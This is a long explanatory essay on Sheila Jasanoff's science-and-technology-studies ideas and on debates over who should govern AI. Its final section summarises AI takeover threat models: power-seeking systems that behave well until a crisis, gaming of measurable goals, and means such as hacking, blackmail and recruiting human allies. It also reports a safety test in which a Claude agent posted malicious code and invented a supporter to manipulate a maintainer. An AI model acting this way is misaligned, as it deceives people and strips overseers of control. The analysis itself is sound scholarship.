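# Sheila Jasanoff on artificial intelligence and algorithms

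## Jasanoff's ideas and her writing on data and algorithms before 2023

Sheila Jasanoff is an Indian-born American scholar of science, technology and law. She is Pforzheimer Professor of Science and Technology Studies at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy, where she founded and directs the Program on Science, Technology and Society. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a degree in mathematics (1963), a doctorate in linguistics (1973) and a law degree (1976). Her first research, as she recalled in 2021 on PolicyCast's *Between Blind Faith and Denial*, compared how four countries regulate cancer-causing chemicals. She was founding chair of Cornell University's science and technology studies department, moved to Harvard in 1998, and in 2022 won the Holberg Prize, which the Harvard Kennedy School describes as the Norwegian government's prize for law, humanities and social sciences.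 Most of her cases come from biotechnology, environmental regulation and climate. Before 2023 she had written a fair amount about data and very little about AI by that name, but she had already developed the ideas she later applied to it.

### Four terms

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how science and technology are made, gain authority and shape society. Jasanoff's early book *The Fifth Branch*, on scientists who advise government, is a good example of work in the field. She told Iqbal in *Fifteen Questions*, an October 2022 Harvard Crimson interview, that these advisers are already making policy. This differs from the usual view that scientists supply facts and officials decide. Where the evidence is uncertain, somebody has to judge which causes to study and how to design the study, and that judgement shapes what officials can decide.

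Co-production is Jasanoff's thesis that people's knowledge of the world and their ways of living in it shape each other. Research organisations often use the same word for inviting farmers or patients into a project. Jasanoff (2021), in *Knowledge for a just climate*, finds this usage too limited because it assumes that everyone already agrees on the purpose of the research. Her own example is climate science. In *A New Climate for Society* (2010), she argued that international assessments established climate change as a global phenomenon but detached knowledge from meaning, because climate facts come from impersonal observation while meaning comes from living in a particular place. The new facts also came with a new claim about who owes what to whom. She remembers a villager in India asking how he could save trees for people not yet born when he could not feed his own children.

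A sociotechnical imaginary is a collectively held picture of a desirable future that people expect to reach through science and technology. Jasanoff (2022) gives an example from data law in her Holberg Lecture, *Democracy in an Unknowable World*. As computers became better at extracting and storing personal information, European lawmakers, unlike American ones, wrote new privacy rules. These included the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some outdated or irrelevant information about themselves removed from search results. She reads the American choice as a preference for the free flow of information whatever the consequences, and the European one as a fear that people cannot grow if old or false records stay attached to them. Her reading is suggestive but loose, because the United States is home to most of the large internet companies and might have made the same choice for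 commercial reasons. She does not try to separate the two explanations.

Jasanoff introduced the phrase "technologies of humility" in a 2003 article to describe methods of making decisions that start from what experts do not know and who may be harmed. In *Sheila Jasanoff: We need technologies of humility*, a later blog post for the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology-assessment body, she reduces the idea to four questions: whether there is another way to evaluate the need that the technology addresses, who is most likely to be hurt, who wins and who loses, and how people can keep learning about the technology. Her example is Venmo, a payment app that shows each diner exactly what he or she owes. A risk assessor would find little wrong with it, since the money arrives safely. Jasanoff worries that friends will stop buying one another rounds of drinks, and that people will notice this loss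 only if they have first asked what the app is for.

### *The Ethics of Invention*

Her fullest treatment of technology and democracy in these years is the book *The Ethics of Invention* (2016). It is organised around controversies, from the Bhopal gas disaster to genetic testing and big data, and opens with three common beliefs that Jasanoff thinks have kept technology out of politics. Goñi (2019), in *Socio-epistemological challenges of democratic innovation*, quotes her definitions. Technological determinism is the theory that a technology, once invented, has "unstoppable momentum" and reshapes society to fit its demands. Technocracy is the view that people do control their inventions, but that only specialists are competent to do so. The language of unintended consequences implies that nobody can usefully think ahead about what will go wrong. These beliefs reinforce one another. If machines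 follow their own logic, there is no moral question to debate, only the technical one of how to make them run well. That becomes a job for engineers, and any failures that still occur are treated as bad luck.

Aftergood (2016), in *Book Review*, summarises determinism, after Jasanoff, as a "semi-conscious belief" that innovation is good in itself and that its frontiers should be pushed as far as possible. Her main evidence against it comes from comparison between countries. Nuclear physics is the same everywhere, yet, as she noted in the Holberg Lecture, Austria banned nuclear power, Germany was phasing it out, and the United States went for decades without building new plants. In an interview about the book, Mother Jones' *Technological Innovation Doesn’t Have to Make Us Less Human*, she also defended the Luddites, the British weavers who broke mechanical looms and are remembered as enemies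 of progress. She argued that the loom brought a new way of living, and that somebody should have thought through what it would do to people who lived by the old one. Her essay against determinism, *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech* (2021), returns to the period and discusses what the Industrial Revolution did to Bengal's textile industry.

Jasanoff argues against technocracy on grounds of both knowledge and values. Regulators who assess risk rely on peer-reviewed science and official advisers, so they miss what a grain-elevator operator knows about storing seed, or what factory workers know about the dangers of their own plant. In Bhopal, for example, some victims of the gas leak sought treatment with thiosulfate, and the clinics that dispensed it were shut down, although the medical establishment had little firm evidence for its position. Her argument from values is that an engineer cannot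 calculate how much continuity, safety or equality people want.

Jasanoff also uses Bhopal to argue against the phrase "unintended consequences". According to ASEE Prism's *Innovation's Dark Side* (2016), the 1984 leak from Union Carbide's pesticide plant killed more than 2,000 people and injured some 200,000. Survivors received $470 million, about 15 percent of the original demand, and nobody held the designers of the faulty process to account, or the officials who let the plant stand in a crowded district. Jasanoff writes that such harm looks unintended because no single actor is in charge of the whole picture. On that view, the phrase describes how companies and governments divide responsibility more than it describes the limits of foresight.

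Jasanoff told Mother Jones that she doubted both the rosy and the catastrophic predictions about technology. She prefers what she calls anticipation. In a May 2022 conference call hosted by the Harvard Kennedy School, she said that people who focus on prediction tend not to ask who will lose if the prediction comes true, and what the losers would say. A government can ask those questions without knowing the future in detail.

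It is less clear how a government should ask it. Jasanoff finds ethics committees too close to the researchers they supervise and too focused on box-ticking, a criticism she later extended to AI. In *The Ethics of Invention*, a review for Times Higher Education, Joyner (2016) notes that Jasanoff has a higher opinion of "GM Nation?", a British public consultation on genetically modified crops that ran from 2001 to 2003. It found much opposition, which Tony Blair's government had not wanted. Jasanoff concludes that none of these methods can replace the "constitutional convention" that society's bargain with technology requires. She uses "constitutional" to describe whatever concerns the basic relations between citizens, states and other powers, whether or not it is written down. Joyner found her less persuasive on how to do better, and the reviewer for ASEE Prism found no specific prescriptions.

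Goñi's objection is more serious. He thinks that when Jasanoff defends citizens' knowledge, she treats them mostly as suppliers of evidence that the experts lack, whereas a citizen may want to protest, refuse or make a commitment. If extra evidence were the only reason to listen to the public, a better-informed committee of experts would do just as well. Her argument from values avoids this problem, but her examples should give it more weight.

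Her view of the law was also less settled than it later became. Joyner reports that she argued legal protection usually lags behind new technology, and in the Rathenau post she calls regulation "often slow-moving". But in the book she writes that the law can "turn back the pages" when technology runs ahead of shared values, which is closer to her later rejection of the idea that law always lags behind technology.

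### Personal data and platforms

Jasanoff devotes a chapter of the book, "Information's Wild Frontiers", to personal data. ASEE Prism lists privacy rights, internet histories that seem impossible to delete, and the collection, sale and weaponization of personal information among the book's concerns. The blurb from the publisher, W. W. Norton, calls social media and search companies "data oligarchs". Jasanoff told Mother Jones that for a society, adopting a technology is close to electing a leader, and that people should take the same responsibility for the result. On the internet, she writes, "we become information". Near the end of the book, she includes the information revolution among the issues that designers have removed from politics by making opportunistic choices that later users inherit and find hard to undo.

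Jasanoff spoke to Mother Jones about the objection that people like their phones and hand over their data willingly. She said people accept technologies that feel liberating more easily than those that feel like controls, but that acceptance out of ignorance or deceit is different from acceptance after open debate. The distinction seems right, but hardly any consumer product has ever gone through such a debate, and she does not say how much debate would be enough.

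By 2022 she had a more definite proposal. On the Kennedy School call she asked why people must opt out of a system that collects their information, when its designers could have made them opt in. She made the same criticism of the privacy pop-ups that followed the European Union's data protection regulation. Her criticism fits the way many websites built the pop-ups better than it fits the regulation, which requires an active yes wherever a company relies on consent. Her reason for preferring opt-in had more to do with democracy than with secrecy. In her view, people cannot act as citizens if others can see into their minds, and she reads the US Bill of Rights as protecting what she calls interiority. She took the chief justice's opinion that police need a warrant to search a cell phone as recognition that the phone has become a store of its owner's thoughts.

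### How observations become data that people act on

In the book Jasanoff worries about what others do with information once they have it. In *Virtual, Visible, and Actionable*, Jasanoff (2017) examines an earlier step, how data are made. Somebody has to notice and record a thing that was hidden and may have had no name. The compiler then has to classify separate incidents as instances of one phenomenon. Even then the data set will not influence anyone in law or policy unless it is "actionable", by which she means that people can perceive something in it and feel that it calls for explanation or remedy, so that an arrangement everyone took for granted looks like a problem.

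The article is about global environmental data, including climate data. Jasanoff traces the political force of these data to three standpoints, which she calls views from nowhere, everywhere and somewhere. The first phrase is familiar from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used it for a description that does not depend on the position of the person giving it. Taken literally, a view from everywhere would combine many observers' reports. A view from somewhere belongs openly to people in a particular place.

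In *Knowledge for a just climate*, which cites the 2017 article, Jasanoff retells a dispute that shows why the choice matters. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Center for Science and Environment in India, objected to counting all carbon emissions as the same and wanted to separate the "luxury emissions" of the rich from the "subsistence emissions" of the poor. Suppose that one district emits 1,000 tonnes from rice fields and cooking fires, and another emits the same amount from air conditioning and second cars. A table with a single column for emissions shows two equal polluters, and a rule based on that table would require equal cuts from both. If the table also recorded the purpose of the emissions, it could support different demands on the two districts.

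The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, ignored the plea. Jasanoff attributes this to the panel's commitment to keeping science apart from policy and its inability to see greenhouse gases as anything but natural objects, rather than to malice. She does not use her three terms in this essay, but the panel's figures look like an attempt at a view from nowhere, and the Indian proposal like a view from somewhere. The panel had a better case than she allows, because somebody would have to decide whether a farmer's motorbike is a luxury, and governments would fight over every such ruling. But her stronger point still holds, which is that using a single column was also a decision, and it suited some countries better than others.

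Applying the argument to algorithmic decisions requires an inference, but a small one. A program that scores borrowers or benefit claimants depends on records that people have already sorted into repaid and defaulted, or honest and fraudulent. Testers can measure how often the program errs by those categories, but this does not show them whether the categories were fair or what the clerks never wrote down. The algorithmic case is also harder because Agarwal and Narain wanted data that would call the existing order into question, while an office that trains a program on past decisions takes much of that order as its standard.

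*Precision justice*, a 2025 article by other scholars, applies the idea of co-production to the calculated grades that British students protested against with the slogan "Your algorithm doesn't know me". The slogan fairly summarizes the objection that people with a view from somewhere have to a view from nowhere.

### The Holberg Lecture and her direct remarks on AI

Jasanoff gave the Holberg Lecture in Bergen on 8 June 2022 on the loss of shared facts, without which, she said, citizens cannot govern themselves. A common view is that ignorant voters are to blame and need experts to guide them. She traces this view to Walter Lippmann, the American journalist who in 1922 described the public as passive and easily misled. She prefers the answer of the philosopher John Dewey, for whom taking part in decisions was the point of democracy. She adapts his answer by asking citizens to decide which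 questions matter, without requiring them to work out the price of carbon or certify a drone. In her view, politicians who go straight to experts for answers have skipped that step.

She had tried this in practice almost twenty years earlier, when she and a few colleagues intervened in a World Trade Organization dispute in which the United States and its allies attacked Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops. The scholars argued that a full judgement of risk should include the displacement of one way of farming by another, and that communities should be free to make technological choices consistent with their own values. Jasanoff calls this freedom epistemic subsidiarity. Their brief had no noticeable effect at the time, though the EU later let member states decide whether to grow authorised crops.

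When facts are disputed, Jasanoff recommends asking how people made them: who claims to know, whose questions they are answering, what evidence they have, who oversees them, and how much room there is for other views. She does not apply these questions to algorithms, though they would also work for a credit score.

The lecture mentions AI only in passing. Jasanoff asks whether engineers should improve AI and facial recognition so that devices can track people more accurately, or whether society should give up some gains in machine intelligence to "claw back more space for individual growth and autonomy". She says that "machines have begun to outthink us", and she compares an ascetic in a Buddhist tale, who can see forty world-cycles into the past and future, to AI and supercomputers.

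Asked about self-driving cars in 2016, Jasanoff told Mother Jones that any debate about the benefits of automation should also cover the people who lose by it. On the 2022 call she complained that donors give half-billion-dollar grants to the study of artificial intelligence and much less to the humanities, and said that "non-artificial intelligence" needed more attention first. When Iqbal asked her which technologies posed the largest existential risks, she said that she generally avoids predicting the future. She then named machine learning as an example of technologies that "morph without control" and deserve scrutiny, along with nanoparticles and biological experiments that are hard to reverse. The phrase "morph without control" is odd because she had argued in a book that technology does not run by itself.

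## Who should govern AI: the Johannesburg lecture and the Harvard conference of 2023

On 14 May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued on NBC's *Meet the Press* that the companies developing AI should set its limits themselves. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he said, in a clip that Fortune (2023) reproduced. According to Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government...*, he also complained that governments always make early rules too restrictive, and said he would much rather the main companies agree among themselves to avoid a "race to the bottom". He did not oppose all government involvement, and had chaired a federal commission on AI that in 2021 recommended that the United States put $40 billion into the technology.

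Engineers may well be the best judges of what an AI system can do, but knowing how to build a language model does not mean knowing what it is reasonable to do with one. Jasanoff disputes Schmidt's claim that outsiders could not say what the "reasonable boundaries" of AI should be. That claim was at issue in her two main public events on AI that year, a lecture in Johannesburg and a conference at Harvard.

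Semafor contrasted Schmidt with Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who both accepted that governments should regulate AI. Experts can still keep control under regulation if they decide which risks the regulators look at. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, make this complaint about the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers and technologists drew up in California in 2017 on the model of an earlier meeting about biotechnology. In their view, the process restricted public engagement and strengthened the industry's hold on AI governance.

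### "Constitutions 2.0"

Jasanoff gave the keynote "Constitutions 2.0: Self, Sovereignty, and Scale in the Age of AI" at the University of the Witwatersrand on 1 November 2023. It opened three days of events for the twentieth anniversary of the Holberg Prize, which she won in 2022. The Holberg Prize's *The South Africa Conversations 2023* (2023) lists all the events. The abstract in the Holberg Prize's *Constitutions 2.0* gives the plan of the talk, not a transcript, and omits the response by the historian and political theorist Achille Mbembe, who also chaired two of the next day's sessions.

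The talk was to start from the claim that the world has entered a new era of globalism. On this account, people at the turn of the last century imagined a class struggle that crossed national borders. Now knowledge and technology cross those borders and change the terms of global politics, but political theorists have been slow to work out what this means for citizens and states. The digital revolution was to be the main example, and the others include generative AI, genome editing, climate change and the threat of nuclear conflict. Jasanoff uses "Constitutions" in her usual broad sense, and "2.0" suggests that the basic relations between citizens and those who hold power over them need a new version.

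The abstract names three "axes": the boundaries of the self, the timing of political action, and the relations between knowledge and power. It does not define the subtitle's three words individually, but "self" easily matches the first axis, which recalls her 2022 remarks on cell phones and interiority. A system that uses people's records to predict what they want raises a similar worry about where a person ends.

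"Sovereignty" seems to belong with knowledge and power. In the abstract of a related paper, "Sovereigns and Subjects in the Digital Age", included in the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Research Workshop*, Jasanoff describes the new sovereigns as "data oligarchs who are not accountable to the people". Her example is Facebook's dealings with the US Congress. Critics gave Congress three strong reasons to regulate: privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and the health and safety of children. None led to much public control, which she blames on legislators' unwillingness to restrain the country's main source of economic growth.

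"Scale" presumably refers to the mismatch between technologies that circulate worldwide and constitutions that apply only within a country's borders, since Jasanoff calls for constitutional thinking "at a transnational level". The title has no word for the remaining axis, time. In the abstract of an earlier talk, she explained it by saying that science and technology have moved political struggle from the present to the future. For example, a company that promises cures from AI can ask to be exempt from rules today in return for benefits in ten years, and citizens get no vote on whether the promise is a good one.

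The lecture also contrasted the "originators" of a technology, who choose what to build and for whom, with its "subjects", who mostly encounter the finished product. Much of the Global South is among the subjects of AI, but Jasanoff wanted to treat it as more than a victim and to ask how STS could help people there put forward their own sociotechnical imaginaries in place of the technology companies'.

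She made a similar point about science in general to the Humboldt Foundation (2024), saying "What we need is not an African CERN", a reference to the European particle physics laboratory. She said other kinds of knowledge deserve support alongside the natural sciences that the Global North prizes. Zeblon Vilakazi, who chaired the Johannesburg lecture, is an awkward example for her because he helped set up South Africa's first experimental research group at CERN. Many people in poorer countries want a place in the existing institutions, or data centres of their own, at least as much as they want an alternative.

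Congress has legal authority over Facebook but, by Jasanoff's own account, failed to use it. A transnational body would begin with less authority and more disagreement among its members. The abstract does not say who would convene such a body or why the United States would accept its decisions.

### The Conference on AI and Democracy

The Harvard conference, four weeks later, was about who might push a government to act. It grew out of a year in which Jasanoff's program worked with Bill de Blasio, a former mayor of New York City. On 28 March he gave a lecture at Harvard, "AI for Cities or Cities for AI: Who Should Decide?", which Jasanoff moderated. Hu and Shah report in *Bill de Blasio Discusses Artificial Intelligence Pitfalls in Harvard Kennedy School Lecture* that he called for licensing, legal liability, product safety requirements and regular congressional hearings. Above all, he attacked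 the "feeling of inevitability" about AI, which is close to Jasanoff's case against technological determinism. According to the Harvard STS Program's *2023 Newsletter* (2023), he also rejected the idea that a race with China should end public debate.

Jasanoff organised the conference with Nicole Bassoff, a doctoral student, and Aishani Aatresh, an undergraduate, in partnership with de Blasio. It ran from 30 November to 2 December and drew about 300 people. The Harvard STS Program's unsigned announcement, *Conference on AI & Democracy* (2023), criticises industry leaders "who insist that regulating AI is mostly a matter for technical experts". It says that arguments for innovation and for American dominance of the industry have closed off wider debate, and it calls for a "people's movement" to bring AI development under democratic control. In her own signed letter in the newsletter, Jasanoff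 wrote more mildly that the conference "broke new ground" by bringing in political figures from labor, local government and Congress as well as academics.

The conference invited people who knew how to organise public pressure, which fits the diagnosis that companies face none. De Blasio told The Harvard Crimson that there was "an absolute lack of infrastructure" for the issue, meaning no activist movement and no healthy national debate, and that people would have to build it "from the grassroots up". Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign to ban landmines, had built a movement against a weapon that armies considered indispensable, and David Hogg had done the same for gun control. Cities had a different reason to be represented, since they deal directly with the residents whom an AI system affects. Boston's chief information officer spoke on the same panel as de Blasio.

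In *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery* (2023), Liz Shuler, president of the main American federation of unions, gave two reasons for including workers. They know the job, so companies should bring them in while still researching a technology, and they have a stake in the result: "If you're not at the table, you're on the menu." The unions could also point to results. The Writers Guild of America had struck for nearly five months that year, and the contract that ended the strike limited how studios could use AI. John Lopez of the guild told the Crimson that the strike was an example of grassroots regulation. Screenwriters had negotiated those limits without being able to build a language model, which is hard to reconcile with what Schmidt had said in May.

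Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, gave another example. He had introduced a bill with Senator Ed Markey under which, as he put it, "no matter how amazing AI gets", it could never launch a nuclear weapon by itself. Legislators could write this rule without the industry's knowledge because it does not depend on what is technically possible. But this is an easy case. A law that requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities has to specify the tests, and legislators need help with that from people who have run such tests.

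Jasanoff had a modest part on stage. On the first evening she and David Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, joined a discussion with Sherry Turkle, the MIT scholar who gave the keynote. Turkle argued that people who turn to chatbots for intimacy lose practice in handling discomfort and being vulnerable, and that this harms democracy because they become less willing to listen to one another. The discussion turned to whether defending "human empathy" against machines would entrench an idea of empathy already shaped by race, class or gender. The next day Jasanoff moderated the panel on competition and security. De Blasio had said in March that neither worries about national security nor the race with China was a reason to shut down debate.

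The movement opposed rule by experts, but many of the speakers on the programme were professors and heads of organisations, and some were insiders. Rama Elluru worked for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that Schmidt (2023) told Congress he chaired, in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting, spoke on the panel about social movements. The programme lists no speaker as a representative of a company that builds large AI models, so the people whom the organisers accused of dominating the conversation had little chance to reply from the platform.

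On the last day, small groups met to write working reports. The program also posted a draft conference statement online for comment. The newsletter describes it as "a public statement on AI governance principles" but does not list the principles, and the announcement of the next event does not mention the statement.

That event was an afternoon symposium on 30 April 2024, which students in the Kennedy School's Global Democracy Caucus organised with Jasanoff's program. Jasanoff spoke on the first panel, about AI and human flourishing, with the philosopher Mathias Risse and Angela Liberatore of the European Research Council. The second panel, on "pathways to action", brought together a State Department official, a member of Markey's staff, a campaigner against online hate and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The Harvard STS Program's *AI & Democracy Symposium* (2024) states that technical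 experts "alone" cannot deal with the threats AI poses to democracy. That claim is easier to defend than the call for a people's movement, and Pichai could probably have agreed with it.

### Collins and Evans on who counts as an expert

At de Blasio's March lecture, Sharad Goel, a Kennedy School professor, described a problem with consulting the public. He had worked on an app that helps people get transport to court, and found it hard to help as many people as possible while serving different neighbourhoods evenly. He admitted that designers like him often don't consult anyone about such choices. When they do, he said, "we end up with this vast variance" in the answers, so somebody still has to decide whose answer counts.

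Collins and Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, had raised the general problem two decades earlier in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They accept much of what Jasanoff says about experts, and grant that STS has solved what they call the Problem of Legitimacy by showing that technical decisions should draw on more people than certified scientists. But they argue that the field has no answer to the Problem of Extension, which is how far participation should go. If scientists have no special access to the truth, it is hard to see why anybody's advice should carry extra weight, or why participation should stop short of the whole population.

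Collins and Evans's solution is to treat expertise as something real, which a person can have whether or not an institution recognises it, and to keep it separate from political rights. Their best-known case is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The farmers knew things about the fells and their flocks that government scientists did not. Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise" as an oxymoron and regard the farmers as experts without certificates, who form small specialist groups. In their view, everyone else keeps the right to vote on nuclear power but has no special claim to be heard on how caesium behaves in soil.

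They also argue that politicians have to act before scientists reach consensus, and so must choose their experts before anyone knows who was right. This is a serious problem for AI, where the systems change while researchers are still arguing about the last ones. A legislator who has to vote this month needs to know whom to believe, and she cannot learn that from advice to be humble about uncertainty.

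Jasanoff replied to Collins and Evans in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), a comment in the journal that had published their article. She gives her own grounds for participation in *Technologies of Humility*, from the same year. There she wants policy-makers to examine four things, starting with framing, which is how a problem is defined before anyone tries to solve it. Collins and Evans ask who is qualified to answer a question, whereas framing concerns who chose the question. In *No Funeral Bells* (2017), Jasanoff and Hilton Simmet argue that the facts used in policy already contain "prior choices of which experiential realities matter", and that governments should have to account for those choices. Brian Wynne (2008), who had carried out the original study of the sheep farmers, similarly does not accept that the essential question is what expertise the public has.

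Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts how many nurses each shift needs. Collins and Evans would let statisticians judge how often the predictions are wrong, and would include nurses, who know that one confused patient can take more time than five quiet ones. Patients, as citizens, would have a say in whether the hospital should use such software. Jasanoff would involve them earlier, when the hospital decides whether the software should predict the smallest safe number of nurses or the number that keeps patients from waiting. If the managers decide this alone, the software may make very few errors but still be designed for a goal that only they chose.

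Applied to AI, the Cardiff argument only partly supports Schmidt. It would give engineers authority over what a model can do, and screenwriters some authority over how it affects screenwriting. Neither group would have the right to set "reasonable boundaries" for everyone, because that right is political. Shuler's first reason for including workers, that they know the job, fits this scheme, while her second, that they have a stake, concerns political rights. Jasanoff's emphasis on framing adds that the public should use those rights before companies fix a system's aims. It also gives citizens a role beyond supplying evidence that experts lack, which addresses the weakness Goñi found in her earlier work.

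The objection is stronger when a dispute is about facts. A large people's movement can still be wrong about whether a safety test measures what its designers claim. Jasanoff asks how experts reached a claim, but in these works she gives no rule for deciding when the public should defer to them. She may also underrate how much framing depends on experts. Goel could see the choice between total trips and even coverage because he had worked on the algorithm. The passengers would have needed him, or somebody with his training, to show them the choice.

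Politics has since made the question more urgent. In *Expertise in Political Contexts*, Caudill (2020) listed the ways in which the first Trump administration ignored or attacked scientific consensus, and urged STS scholars to put aside their internal quarrels and defend expertise. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), replying to later critics, began by saying that both sides wanted to protect expertise from the new US government. Jasanoff has argued, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that insisting on the superior authority of science will not restore trust. She recommends framing policy questions more inclusively and paying more attention to dissent. Her argument is causal, and would be more convincing with evidence from places that had tried this approach.

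In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) returns to the Cumbrian case with AI and other information technologies in mind. He is as worried as Caudill about governments that deny science, but he also thinks policy-makers give too much weight to people who can design and code. These people understand one part of a system that also includes its users, its owners and the places where it operates. This is a better answer to Schmidt than a general distrust of experts, because Waldman identifies what the engineers' knowledge leaves out.

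Companies have also tried involving the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write rules for a chatbot, as promising first steps. By Jasanoff's standard they start too late, because a company had already decided to build the product and chose what to ask about it. Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide the future of AI, and she offers a plan for including the public. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear from experts and then deliberate. Choosing by lot avoids the Problem of Extension, because it limits the number of participants without asking them to prove their expertise.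 Somebody still has to write the assembly's question, and by Jasanoff's argument the public should help write it.

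## The 2024 Harvard podcast: AI risk and the limits of expert ethics

In April 2024 Jasanoff debated AI with two Harvard colleagues, Martin Wattenberg and Susan Murphy, on the university's podcast *Harvard Thinking*. Wattenberg is a computer scientist who studies what neural networks do internally, and Murphy is a statistician who designs algorithms that give suggestions to people with health problems. Both have the technical knowledge that Schmidt thought outsiders lacked. Harvard published the transcript under the headline "Is AI friend or foe? Wrong question". In it, Jasanoff discusses AI in far more detail than she did in the Holberg Lecture.

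### Extinction without a pathway

The host, Samantha Laine Perfas, began by asking what is so scary about AI. Jasanoff answered that after decades of studying risk, she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". She said journalists and novelists linked AI with extinction but said very little about how AI would cause it. She guessed that AI systems might take control of nuclear arsenals or displace the human capacity to think. She said AI's promises were described in far more detail, and this "imbalance in the imagination" troubled her.

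The best-known warning of the time fits her description. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no mechanism for extinction, although researchers had already published several.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, described two ways AI could go wrong. One arises because machine learning is better at pursuing goals that can be measured quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals behind them, such as less crime. In his scenario, a police force that relies on it gets better at discouraging complaints and hiding its failures, and companies and legislatures go the same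 way. People do get richer for a while, so nobody can point to the moment when things went wrong, and eventually human reasoning has too little influence to change course.

The other pathway begins with training. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence for its own ends will also perform well, because doing so gets it deployed. It keeps behaving well until a war or a cyberattack sets off so many automated failures at once that people cannot regain control.

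In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The first two are that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand power, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that merely look safe enough to use. The last three are that some of the systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, that this will grow until humanity permanently loses control, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and arrived at about 5 percent overall, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. This structure lets sceptics say which premise they reject. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*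 (2023) made this easier by matching its own claims to Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith also listed the means a system might use, including hacking, theft, blackmail and weapons, and admitted that the list was speculative.

Both of Jasanoff's guesses were already in print. Carlsmith's list includes nuclear weapons, and the displacement of human thinking resembles Christiano's first pathway. Her complaint applied fairly to the media and the 2023 statement, but not to the research.

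It is also hard to reconcile with her own "technologies of humility," which start from what experts do not know. Christiano gives a reason for vagueness in this case: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely," because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. And the promises are less specific than she suggests. A company that says AI will cure cancer names an outcome without saying how AI would bring it about, just as the signatories did in 2023.

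Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later took up the question of means. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he writes that his team tried to show that AI was not a conclusive extinction threat in any scenario. They found that a nuclear war using all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone if AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves, and a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible. An AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical means, get help from humans and be able to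 keep operating without them.

Christiano and Carlsmith were worried about people permanently losing control, which requires less than extinction does. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) do expect extinction, but their opening key points are more about why a superintelligent system would probably have the wrong goals than about how it would kill anyone.

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto on AI safety. He opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be in charge and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*,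 an interview published a week later, he told Patel (2026) that the risk over the next year alone was nearer 10 percent than 1 percent.

Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that he also described some of the steps: a capable system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. He could point to a British safety test, recounted by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and invented a supporter to win over the human who maintained the software.

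Jasanoff's complaint now applies only to the end of Christiano's story. He is fairly specific about how people might lose control, but much less so about what happens to them afterwards, beyond saying that many would quite likely die. A government can act without settling how a takeover would end. For example, it can require companies to guard their models against theft.

### Brakes and instruments

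Wattenberg did not defend the talk of extinction. He mainly felt uncertain about AI, which he compared with the steam engine. Early engines blew up, and people rightly worried about that, but they could hardly have foreseen industry's later effects on factory workers or the ozone layer. He wanted researchers to watch closely and gather information.

Jasanoff liked this answer and asked whose job it would be to watch. She trained as an environmental lawyer, and in her experience societies chronically fail to pay for monitoring. They invest in the accelerator and neglect the brakes, because "Brakes are not as exciting as accelerators." Industry, for example, invested in production long before it invested in managing waste, and changed only after disasters such as the contamination around nuclear weapons plants.

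Wattenberg found the metaphor too narrow. He said a safe driver also needs a clear view, a speedometer, a check-engine light and an airbag. For AI, the airbag might be an economic cushion for people who lose out because of it. His own research on how neural networks work and affect the world was an attempt to supply some of the instruments. Jasanoff replied that she was talking about where the money goes, and that careful analysis never gets the same resources as "move quickly and break things".

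Carlsmith's comparison with climate change supports Jasanoff's view that detecting a danger is of little use if societies won't slow down. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. But he also notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back nuclear power, perhaps by more than was good for them. Jasanoff herself had used the long American pause in building reactors as evidence that societies can steer technology. Her claim that "we just don't do it" is therefore too strong, since her own example of nuclear waste suggests that societies do restrain technologies, usually after a disaster.

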